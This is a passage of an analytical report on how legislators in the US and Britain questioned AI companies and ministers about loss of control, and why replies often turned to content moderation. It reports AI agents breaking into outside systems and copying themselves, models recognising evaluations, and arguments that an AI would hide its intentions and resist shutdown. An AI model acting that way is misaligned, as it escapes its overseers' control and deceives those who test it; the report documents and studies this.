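Much of the hearing was about other things, including liability. Hawley asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already cover some cases. But he said criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is a problem when an autonomous system does the damage. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability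 for injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if it wasn't careless.

Ohm was describing the case that Altman's 2023 letter on liability had left out, in which nobody orders the damage. Liability is therefore relevant here, but it works by making companies fear having to pay damages, and nobody will be collecting them after a catastrophe on the scale that worries Kokotajlo. The courts may settle part of the question first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but, Liu notes, acknowledged that the breach was serious.

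Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment from hackers, moved the discussion towards misuse. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily producing new kinds of attack. He described an attacker who had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

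A person planned that attack, so it isn't an example of rogue AI. But the hearing's title covered "AI agent attacks" of any kind, and decent passwords also make a utility somewhat safer from an agent that nobody is directing. Gaudette's advice helps protect the places an escaped agent might break into, but it doesn't help keep the agent from escaping.

China came up because some witnesses wanted to slow AI development. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because China might not accept similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Both senators were making a fair objection to a specific remedy, whereas an executive who talked about China when asked how to stop a model copying itself would be changing the subject.

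Gallego doubted the objection anyway. He asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society. Chinese leaders might fear losing control of AI for the same reasons they fear losing control of anything else, but they might not notice the danger in time.

Senators and independent witnesses did all of this steering. No AI developer testified, so the hearing is good evidence of what senators had begun to worry about but almost no evidence of how companies respond to those worries.

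### Ten hours in New York

Five days later, on 5 October, four of the companies did have to answer, at a New York City Council hearing called "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence". The council sat as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists the hearing at ten hours and eight minutes, with 106 speakers, and links to the recording and a full transcript.

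Council Speaker Julie Menin had announced the companies' representatives in advance (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Anthropic chose Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. OpenAI chose Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Shane Cahill, a director of AI policy and legislation, would speak for Meta, and Alice Friend, global director of AI and emerging technology policy, for Google. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

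Three former employees of the companies also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that this could end in human extinction. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Kokotajlo repeated much of what he had told the Senate and added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what its agents had done.

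They didn't keep strictly to loss of control either. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports Turner's claim that a Google contract with the Pentagon had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". Turner had sent the head of DeepMind 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and Google signed while two senior policy executives were still considering them.

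Menin asked the companies' witnesses to "quantify the risk posed by AI" in a worst-case catastrophe, which could mean either how bad the catastrophe would be or how likely it is. Dwyer took it to mean how likely and said, "I don't know". Dwyer added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable", and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control.

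Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer then said again that the percentage didn't matter, that "the commitment to safety" did, and that OpenAI had that commitment. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) includes both replies.

Menin gave Dwyer's first reply too little credit. Dwyer admitted to not knowing, accepted that catastrophe was possible, and named a condition for training a model. The condition was about human control, not users, so the reply answered the question directly, though without a number. Its weakness is that anyone who claims an extremely strong case for a model's safety is claiming that the chance of losing control of it is very small, and judging that case requires estimating the percentage. Menin was asking for something like the accident figures for nuclear plants that Stuart Russell had described to senators in 2023.

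An obvious follow-up would be whether OpenAI had such a case for the models that got out in July. Dwyer's second reply was "no answer", since every company at the table could claim a commitment to safety.

BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* reports that Cahill told Menin he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. She found it "troubling at best" that he couldn't quantify such a serious risk. His reply also counts as "no answer". It suggests that Meta has a figure or a method, but he gave the council neither.

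Stan reports that staff from all four companies were unable to put a number on the worst case. This is too little information to classify the answers from Anthropic and Google, because a witness can give no number and still reply directly, by explaining why any estimate would be guesswork and then describing how the company contains its agents. A witness who promises to get back to the council also gives no number, but has not replied directly.

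During the day, the companies also said that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were intensely focused on safety, and they were open to some of the council's proposals. Dwyer said that AI could help scientists develop cancer treatments. That would belong under "another subject" if it had been the reply to Menin's question, but BKReader reports it as part of a more general discussion of benefits.

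None of the replies to Menin that reporters quoted relied on a usage policy, a refusal or a filter. Reporters picked the exchanges that made the Speaker angry and quoted only a few sentences from a very long day, so the quotes don't show how often companies gave such answers. But where the best-known company answers since the July incident were evasive, they were evasive in a different way from the one this report examines.

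Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, brought up content too. He asked the companies which guardrail they would fight hardest to prevent, and why. He also cited a conversation with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself, since staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. But his prepared statement, in New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), dwells on shootings planned with chatbots, suicides, sexual images and scams. In it, he treats the idea that AI will take over the world as one of two unhelpful extremes.

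A lawyer from EPIC, a privacy group, likewise urged the council to deal with harms already affecting New Yorkers. The council's ten bills ranged from a kill switch to deceptive deepfakes, so a company that talked about deepfakes that day would often have been answering the question.

### Lawmakers moved further than companies

Lawmakers' questions changed. None of the senators' written questions to Altman in 2023 mentioned loss of control, and neither did any of the 12 that five senators sent him in 2024. By September 2026, a senator was investigating models "going rogue" and had used the phrase in a hearing's title.

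The questions were also about something that had happened. "What did your models set out to do?" has a factual answer, which the company either gives or withholds. It is much harder to change the subject from that to parental controls than from a question about what a superintelligence might do one day.

Some of this change began before the incident. *Congress Asks Better Questions* found "some excellent questions" at the House hearing of June 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, with its broad definition of loss of control, also dates from 2025. The incident probably brought in more lawmakers and made them blunter.

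Coxon's resignation makes it harder to tell whether lawmakers were responding to the break-ins. He announced it on 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Hawley and Van Hollen wrote to Altman. ABC News thought lawmakers were reacting to both events. The August letters from Sanders and the House Democrats came before the resignation, so the break-ins evidently had some effect by themselves. There is no way to separate the effects of the two events on the September letters.

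It is much less clear that the companies' answers changed. The table compares what each company told lawmakers before the incident with its reply to Menin.

| Company | Before July 2026 | In New York, October 2026 | Class of the New York reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman said in May 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong", and later that day proposed tests for self-copying | No number, a standard based on human control, then a commitment to safety | Direct, then no answer |
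| Anthropic | Clark said in June 2025 that safety testing might reduce the risks | No number | Too little to classify |
| Google | Walden described general reviews in January 2026 and referred to company papers | No number | Too little to classify |
| Meta | Sherman said in February 2026 that progress would be gradual, and cited tests for weapons and hacking | No framework to hand | No answer |

If anything, Meta told the council less in October than it had told the British Parliament in February. OpenAI talked about human control, which it had already raised with the British government in 2023.

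OpenAI also had no settled way of answering before July 2026. In 2023, Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. At his first major hearing of Donald Trump's second term, he opposed all meaningful regulation and behaved as if AI had no major downsides, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz is a fierce critic, but the reversal on licensing is documented. Because OpenAI's answers changed that much without a break-in to explain it, they could have changed back for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

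The largest shift in what companies said came outside any hearing. In September, nearly two months after the break-in became public, Amodei, Altman and Musk all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News reported that they did so days after Coxon's resignation. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they had not meaningfully slowed down yet.

The witnesses differed as well. Google sent its head of human rights to Parliament and Meta sent a privacy officer, while the New York witnesses were policy directors and the head of a team that tests for dangerous abilities. The New York group would probably have given better answers even if nothing had happened in July. Menin's question was also narrower than the ones in London. A witness can describe how a company manages the risk of extinction without having a figure for it. Altman and SpaceXAI might have given the least forthcoming answers,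 but they aren't in the comparison because they didn't attend.

A fairer test would be to ask the same person an old question again. A committee could ask Rob Sherman whether he still expects gradual progress to leave time for safeguards, given that OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing.

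## Why would a question about control get an answer about content?

When Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited the Online Safety Act in reply to a question about superintelligence, she may have been dodging the question. Or she may have misunderstood it, fallen back on the closest existing law, or believed that online harms mattered more. A transcript doesn't record motives, but each explanation implies something different about who will answer the wrong question and what happens when somebody objects. The exchanges described so far can therefore be evidence for or against each one.

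When questions about loss of control got clear replies about content, most of those replies came from British ministers. Company executives more often answered directly, vaguely, or by citing a measure against misuse. A good explanation also has to account for this difference between ministers and executives.

### Answering an easier question by accident

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2018) calls this attribute substitution in the text of his Nobel lecture. He and Shane Frederick define it as judging something that is hard to assess by assessing a related thing that comes to mind more readily. For example, a person estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may base the figure on how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

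Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment about Tom W., an invented graduate student who was intelligent and tidy but had little creativity or sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them.

The people ranking likelihood were psychology graduate students at major universities, so they knew the relevant statistics. They also had good reason to distrust the description, because the researchers told them that a psychologist had written it when Tom was in high school, using tests of doubtful validity. They should have relied mostly on how many students each field has, and the researchers had deliberately made Tom resemble students in the less popular fields. Even so, the two groups' rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

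According to Kahneman, people in this position understand the question. They "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one", and they correct or drop the answer once they notice. If witnesses and ministers are making the same mistake, pointing it out should get a better answer.

Alexandria Walden, Google's head of human rights, seems to have made this kind of slip in her evidence about the invented football match. She brought up a watermark for images twice before an MP explained that he didn't necessarily mean images. A witness who was deliberately evading the question would have chosen a less obviously irrelevant answer.

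Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, noticed the problem and still had no answer. When Dame Chi Onwurah told him he had found one gap in the law and asked for others, he offered to set online safety aside but named no second gap.

The theory also fits badly with the prepared lines in the House of Lords. Attribute substitution describes quick, intuitive judgments, but ministers repeated nearly the same sentences on different days. Whoever drafted those sentences could have made the same substitution, but had plenty of time to notice it.

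### When the questioner supplies the easier question

Kahneman describes a survey in which Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the question about happiness came first, the two answers were almost uncorrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman argues that thinking about dates stirs up a feeling that is still there when students judge their life as a whole.

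Senator Richard Blumenthal did something similar when he questioned Sam Altman in May 2023. He suggested jobs as an answer before asking for Altman's biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Ten weeks later Blumenthal asked about AI systems acting on their own, without suggesting another topic, and got three direct answers. This suggests that the wording matters, though it is far from a controlled experiment, because the witnesses were different and two of them were professors who had thought hard about the subject.

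Several peers gave ministers similar openings to talk about online safety. Lord Stevenson raised Ofcom, the communications regulator, before Lloyd did. Baroness Foster had talked about AI teddy bears before Lord Leong turned to chatbots, and the peer who doubted that the government took superintelligence seriously had also complained about bots. A minister with a page of prepared lines will naturally look for one that matches something in the question.

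In May 2026, Iqbal Mohamed asked about existential risk and the weakness of voluntary commitments, which did not invite an answer about content. Narayan still replied with new rules for chatbots. But Mohamed had also asked for "enforceable standards", and the government had just acquired rules it could enforce on chatbots.

### The powers ministers already have

A minister who wants to show that the government is acting will cite its laws, regulators and staff. In Britain, many of these come from the effort to regulate social media. Ofcom has specialist staff and can impose large fines. AISI has the expertise on dangerous models but no legal power to stop a company from releasing one.

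If this explains the ministers' replies, they should mention a range of existing powers, and content should come up only because some of those powers cover it. Lloyd's reply on 26 January fits well. Along with the Online Safety Act, she cited data protection guidance and a scheme for medical devices, neither of which concerns content moderation.

The replies should also differ depending on whether someone asks what the government knows or what it will make companies do, and they mostly do. When Lord Tarassenko asked for an expert commission, Leong described AISI's tests for self-replication and deception. When Lord Hunt objected that nothing stopped companies from building superintelligence, Lloyd talked about regulating AI at the point of use. The main exception is the reply to Viscount Colville, who asked about a law on catastrophic-risk assessments and was told about skills training and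 investment, though ministers could have mentioned existing regulators.

This is the best explanation for what the ministers said, but it doesn't explain what they left out. They could have admitted that no British law covers the development of a dangerous model. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom came close when he told a committee that his regulator had no powers over the models themselves. A minister who said the same would be asked why the government hadn't sought such powers, which may be why none of them volunteered it.

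### Two meanings of "safety"

Social media companies have long used "trust and safety" to mean dealing with problems such as pornography, racism and harassment, while researchers who worry about catastrophe use "AI safety" to mean keeping powerful systems under human control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes the case of Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. If someone OpenAI brought in to work on AI safety had only just learned the difference, a minister with a broad brief could easily miss it.

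Official documents also differ on what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The blueprint's idea of safety includes independent audits and protection from discrimination when people use a system normally. The bill mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet one document's standard for safety and fail the other's.

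Wang calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for different groups to share without agreeing on a definition. This looseness lets people with different worries support the same executive order. It also lets a speaker answer a question about control by talking about content, because both are called safety.

Neither group can simply claim the word for itself. Wang quotes Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, who asked at the 2023 summit whether an abusive partner's deepfakes were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) makes a similar objection, that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased systems don't make anyone unsafe.

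If the word "safety" causes the confusion, ministers should talk about content when a question mentions safety and about control when it mentions extinction. Some exchanges fit this pattern. An MP who asked about "safety-by-design principles" was told about the Online Safety Act, and Lord Fairfax, who wanted AI to be "safe and controllable", was told about making chatbots safe for children.

But Lloyd was asked about superintelligence and Narayan about existential risk, and neither phrase suggests parental controls. The government had also removed "safety" from AISI's name in February 2025, about a year before these exchanges. The ambiguity may do more harm earlier, when someone in a department or company decides who should handle a question about "AI safety". That could be why Google chose a human rights specialist to answer a question about extinction, though it hasn't explained the choice.

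### Refusals are easy to count

A company can measure how well its model refuses dangerous requests by writing a list of them and counting the refusals. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave Congress such a count for a DeepSeek model. Anyone could understand the result, and another lab with the same questions could check it.

There is no equivalent test for control. A tester would need to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, including when it believes it is unobserved, and a capable model may recognise the test. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation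 of the Hugging Face break-in, considers the companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove.

Anthropic has probably gone further than most in trying to answer the question in writing. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment in eight main claims. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report gives four lines of evidence for this claim, two under headings that call such misalignment "unlikely" and two under headings that call it "somewhat unlikely".

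Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but to much less if they share a weakness, for instance if the models behave well because they know when someone is testing them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, where it writes that models' awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a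 higher risk.

The outside evaluator's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants a number, because the evaluator agreed with the company on the level of risk but thought the evidence couldn't establish it.

METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if informed people can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

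Evaluators are trying to do better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on misalignment risks from the AI agents these companies use internally.

The companies also began working on misuse measures first. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks had until then come into force "primarily to address risks related to high-stakes human misuse". Staff who have spent two years building and testing filters will have more to tell a senator about filters than about control. Even so, the company took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

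If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to cite refusals when someone asks for tests or numbers. Altman's June 2023 letter fits, since he gave refusal targets as an example when Senator John Kennedy asked which tests a model must pass. The companies' safety frameworks also fit, since they scored much better on safeguards against misuse than on assurance against loss of control.

The lack of a measure makes a substitute tempting, but witnesses don't have to use one, as the New York hearing in October 2026 showed. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked for a number, which was a good opportunity to offer a refusal rate, but none of the replies that reporters quoted included one. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI admitted to not knowing.

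### Dodging on purpose

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, said the job had taught him to "answer the question you wish you were asked". *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) quotes this advice and reports four experiments on whether listeners notice when someone follows it.

Most participants watched a short clip of a mock political debate, though in one experiment they only heard it. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and about illegal drugs in others. Participants then chose from four options the question they thought he had been answering, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

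The table shows how many listeners correctly remembered the question. Except in the last column, the figures for the first experiment are for people who had no special instructions.

| Experiment | He answered the question asked | He answered a similar question | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 333 people | 88% | 39% | 69% when researchers told listeners to watch for dodges |
| 2: 243 people, audio only | 82% | 54% | 70% when the question was about the War on Terror |
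| 3: 275 people | 84% | 67% | 84% when he answered the right question with a lot of "um"s |
| 4: 288 people | 85% | 39% | 88% when the text of a dodged question stayed on screen |

Many listeners who forgot the question about drugs believed that the moderator had asked about health care. Rogers and Norton think this happens because people listening to a stranger are busy deciding whether they like and trust him, and assume that he will stick to the subject. In the first experiment, 25% of listeners told to concentrate on their feelings about the speaker remembered the question about drugs, compared with 39% of those given no special instructions. The difference wasn't significant, which suggests that listeners judge speakers this way by default.

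Listeners also rated the speaker about as highly when he dodged a question well. In the second experiment, they scored him from 1 to 6 on traits such as honesty and likeability. He got 3.46 for answering the question asked and 3.28 for answering a similar one, a gap small enough to be chance. His rating fell to 2.75 when he answered a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care. In the third experiment, he scored 2.78 for answering the right question hesitantly, well below the 3.24 he got for a smooth dodge.

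A reply about misuse resembles an answer to a question about loss of control, because both subjects involve dangerous AI and many deaths. The experiments suggest that many viewers won't notice the difference, and they would be more likely to notice Leong answering a question about catastrophe by talking about small businesses. After Rob Sherman of Meta answered a question about extinction by talking about tests for weapons and hacking, Lord Alton moved on to what governments could do together.

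However, many of the questioners did notice. Gary Marcus told senators that Altman had never named his worst fear, and Hunt, Onwurah and Menin all objected to the replies they got. These people had asked the questions themselves or cared a great deal about the answers. Rogers and Norton studied bystanders, and they say that listeners in a direct conversation might do better or worse. Their experiments are therefore a better guide to how the public responds to a clip than to how a committee responds in the room.

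The studies also can't show that anyone dodged deliberately, because the researchers wrote the speaker's lines. A prepared answer is weak evidence of intent to dodge, because British ministers prepared their direct answers about AISI as well as their answers about chatbots.

It is easiest to suspect that a speaker is dodging a question on purpose when they stay vague after someone has pointed out the dodge. After Marcus's complaint in May 2023, Altman said only that AI could go "quite wrong". He had a better answer, because later that day he gave Kennedy the example of a model copying itself. He may not have wanted to describe the end of the world on live television, or he may just have been improvising.

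The fourth experiment points to a simple remedy, which is to leave the question on screen while the witness answers. It has to be the full question, because Rogers and Norton warn that a vague label such as "the economy" might make dodging easier. "AI safety" would be a bad label for the same reason. Written answers in Parliament already appear beneath the question, which may be one reason those on loss of control were mostly on topic, although officials also have days to write them.

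### The case for putting present harms first

Some people talk about present harms because they think those matter more. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how much attention superintelligence gets.

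They argue that nobody has shown that superintelligence will arrive. Once people treat it as inevitable, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it, who should be allowed to, and under what conditions. Citizens then lose their say in these political decisions.

Müller and Spielkamp also distrust estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, because these come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. If somebody multiplies even a 1% chance by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs every present concern. They think this makes a guess look like a calculation. It also treats rights as something that a large enough benefit can cancel out, which many ethical traditions reject.

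They also point to another route to disaster. Human rights violations can weaken a democracy, which may then be unable to co-operate with others against any serious threat. They consider this about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say it gets far less attention because it is harder to model.

In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders add that present harms, such as biased policing and hiring systems that rate women lower, are well documented. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the existential risks to be visible early enough to change course. Sherman told Parliament much the same thing in 2026.

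Olle Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, replies that the danger follows from a few plausible premises. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search and probably didn't reach the maximum possible intelligence, so a machine could be much better than people at whatever it takes to gain power. Such a machine may arrive fairly soon. Unless its developers succeed in giving it goals that fit human values, it may have other goals. And almost any goal would give it reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources.

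It would also have a reason to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them, so we can't count on seeing the danger coming. Häggström admits that the premise about goals is "not literally proven", but thinks it is reckless to use uncertainty as a reason to assume that nothing will happen for decades.

This argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, the victims would include people alive today, so even a government that cared only about its current citizens would have to take an interest. The objection to multiplying by future generations is a decent one, but it applies to a different argument for worrying about extinction. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, the two sides mainly disagree about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI system that people can't control.

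They also disagree about whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other. Häggström describes two early, inconclusive studies. One found that AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms, gained attention and resources in 2023 after two open letters about extreme risk made headlines. In the other, an experiment, people became more supportive of action on present risks after reading about extreme ones.

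The incidents of 2026 have weakened the claim that loss of control is pure speculation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, so a misuse filter might have helped. The incidents involved no attempt to take over the world, and they don't show that extinction is likely.

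The four incidents make it harder to rely on seeing trouble in advance. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of others in which Claude also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Müller and Spielkamp could fairly respond that break-ins like these are present harms, and that they have been asking for companies to be held accountable for such harms now.

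People who sincerely put present harms first have no reason to hide it, so if this explanation is right, they should change the subject openly. Narayan did so when he called the move away from "very long-term questions" a helpful shift. Sherman called the extreme risks remote, and Jumaane Williams told the New York council that talk of an AI takeover was unhelpful. The explanation fits Leong less well, because he didn't say that another question mattered more. He claimed to have dealt with the original one, offering child protection as evidence that the government was ready for rapid AI progress.

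### Lobbying, money and liability

Companies might prefer to talk about content because rules on content would cost them less than limits on building powerful models. They also have practical reasons to care about content, since an offensive chatbot embarrasses its maker within hours and British law sets large fines for platforms that break the rules on illegal content. But a motive doesn't prove that a company acted on it, so it matters what companies have asked lawmakers for.

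Schneier and Sanders report that large American companies lobbied the EU to exempt their general-purpose AI from the tightest rules in its AI law. Such an exemption would leave more of the burden on the businesses that use the models. It resembles IBM's argument to the Senate that the law should regulate uses of AI, and the British policy of regulating at the point of use. Their report is evidence that companies lobbied against strict duties on developers, but not that they told anyone to talk about content or that British ministers got their policy from them.

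Altman's June 2023 letter to senators is more relevant, because he wrote that a liability law should consider a developer's safeguards and rules for users. Under such a law, usage policies and filters could help a company defend itself in court. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to draw attention to them, though Altman was answering a question about liability rather than catastrophe.

Commercial interest could also lead companies to talk about extinction. Müller and Spielkamp argue that companies like talking about it because it lets them appear responsible without threatening their current business. Schneier and Sanders think the expensive regulations Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were calling for in 2023 would protect big companies from start-ups. If a company profits both from discussing extinction and from avoiding the subject, we can't predict which it will do from its commercial interest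 alone.

A more careful version is that companies favour whichever rules would burden them least at the time. Altman requested a licensing agency in 2023 and opposed significant regulation two years later. That would fit this explanation, but he may also have sincerely changed his mind or wanted to please a new administration. Internal messages or detailed lobbying records could help distinguish these possibilities.

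### Which explanations fit which speakers

| Speaker | Reply | Best explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Leong | Online safety law and Ofcom | They cited the powers they had, and peers had often mentioned online harms first | Why neither said that no law stops a company from developing superintelligence |
| Narayan | New rules for chatbots | Existing powers, and a sincere preference for dealing with present harms | Why he could name no other gap in the law |
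| Altman at the May 2023 hearing | Jobs, then "quite wrong" | Blumenthal suggested jobs | Why he stayed vague after Marcus objected |
| Altman in his June 2023 letter | Refusal targets | Refusals are easy to measure | Why he left out the self-copying test he had suggested in May |
| Walden | General governance, and a watermark in reply to another question | An honest slip by someone outside her specialism | Why Google sent her |
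| Sherman | Gradual progress, and tests for weapons and hacking | He thought the extreme risks were remote | Whether he would say the same after the break-ins of 2026 |
| xAI's safety framework | Detailed limits on misuse and none on loss of control | Misuse is easier to define and measure | Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the same difficulty, wrote more |

Deliberate evasion could explain several of the gaps in the last column. Altman's "quite wrong" is the most likely case, but proving it would take a briefing note or a former colleague's account.

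The explanation for the ministers' answers is easier to test. If Parliament gave AISI the power to block a dangerous model, ministers would have a relevant law to cite when asked about superintelligence. If they still talked about chatbots, it would be much harder to believe they were only describing the powers they had.

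## How did AI safety become an argument about censorship?

The double meaning of "safety" also mattered outside hearings. Technology companies used the word for their limits on posts and chatbots, so anyone who disliked those limits had a reason to dislike "AI safety", even if they had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI.

### Gemini's Founding Fathers

In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black. On 2 March, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to a lawyer for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wanted documents showing whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with companies" to censor lawful speech in AI, according to NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024). He also asked to interview Gemini's senior director of product and the director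 of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

*The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) argued that the term now covered almost anything that could go wrong with software. The article cited Google's recent transfer of 90% of an AI ethics team to its Trust and Safety team, and the responsibilities of the new US AI Safety Institute, which ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

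The article came out six days after Jordan's letter. In it, someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisers worried that people were grouping content moderation, which is inherently political, with nonpolitical work on bioweapons. The attendee thought this might lead conservatives to see all of AI safety as "woke AI".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on extreme risks, advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

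Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, found it absurd to use the same term for the survival of civilisation and for how many women in headscarves appear in pictures of car mechanics. He called the confusion "purposeful" and thought it helped people obsessed with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias, most of whom he considered scornful of extinction risk, were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

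Neither man offered evidence of a plan, and some of the confusion was certainly innocent, as Scott Aaronson's had been when he joined OpenAI.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the critics had the history backwards. In Nelson's account, academic researchers and then companies' trust and safety teams had first worked out what safe algorithms require and had always defined safety broadly, while the British government had tried to narrow the term to advanced AI. Albergotti thought that for most of the past decade only a small group of people worried about catastrophe had used the term.

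Both histories could be accurate, since these groups had little to do with each other. Nelson's history makes it harder to claim that anyone stole the word. But the attendee worried about what conservatives would do when they heard the word, which doesn't depend on who used it first.

### JD Vance in Paris

By 11 February 2025 conservatives were in power in the US, and JD Vance, the new vice-president, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records his four main points. Three were that America would stay ahead in AI, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that AI would help workers. The other was that AI must stay free of ideological bias and that nobody should turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

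Mannes's *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* quotes Vance recalling image generators that "tried to tell us" George Washington was black and that America's First World War soldiers were women. Vance had Gemini or something very like it in mind. He called the images ridiculous and concluded from them that AI systems must never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

His argument about speech is worth taking seriously. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies take down material and police "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe, but said that stopping a predator from preying on a child is different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers false. Someone can agree with all of this and still want AI agents to be checked for whether they will copy themselves to another server.

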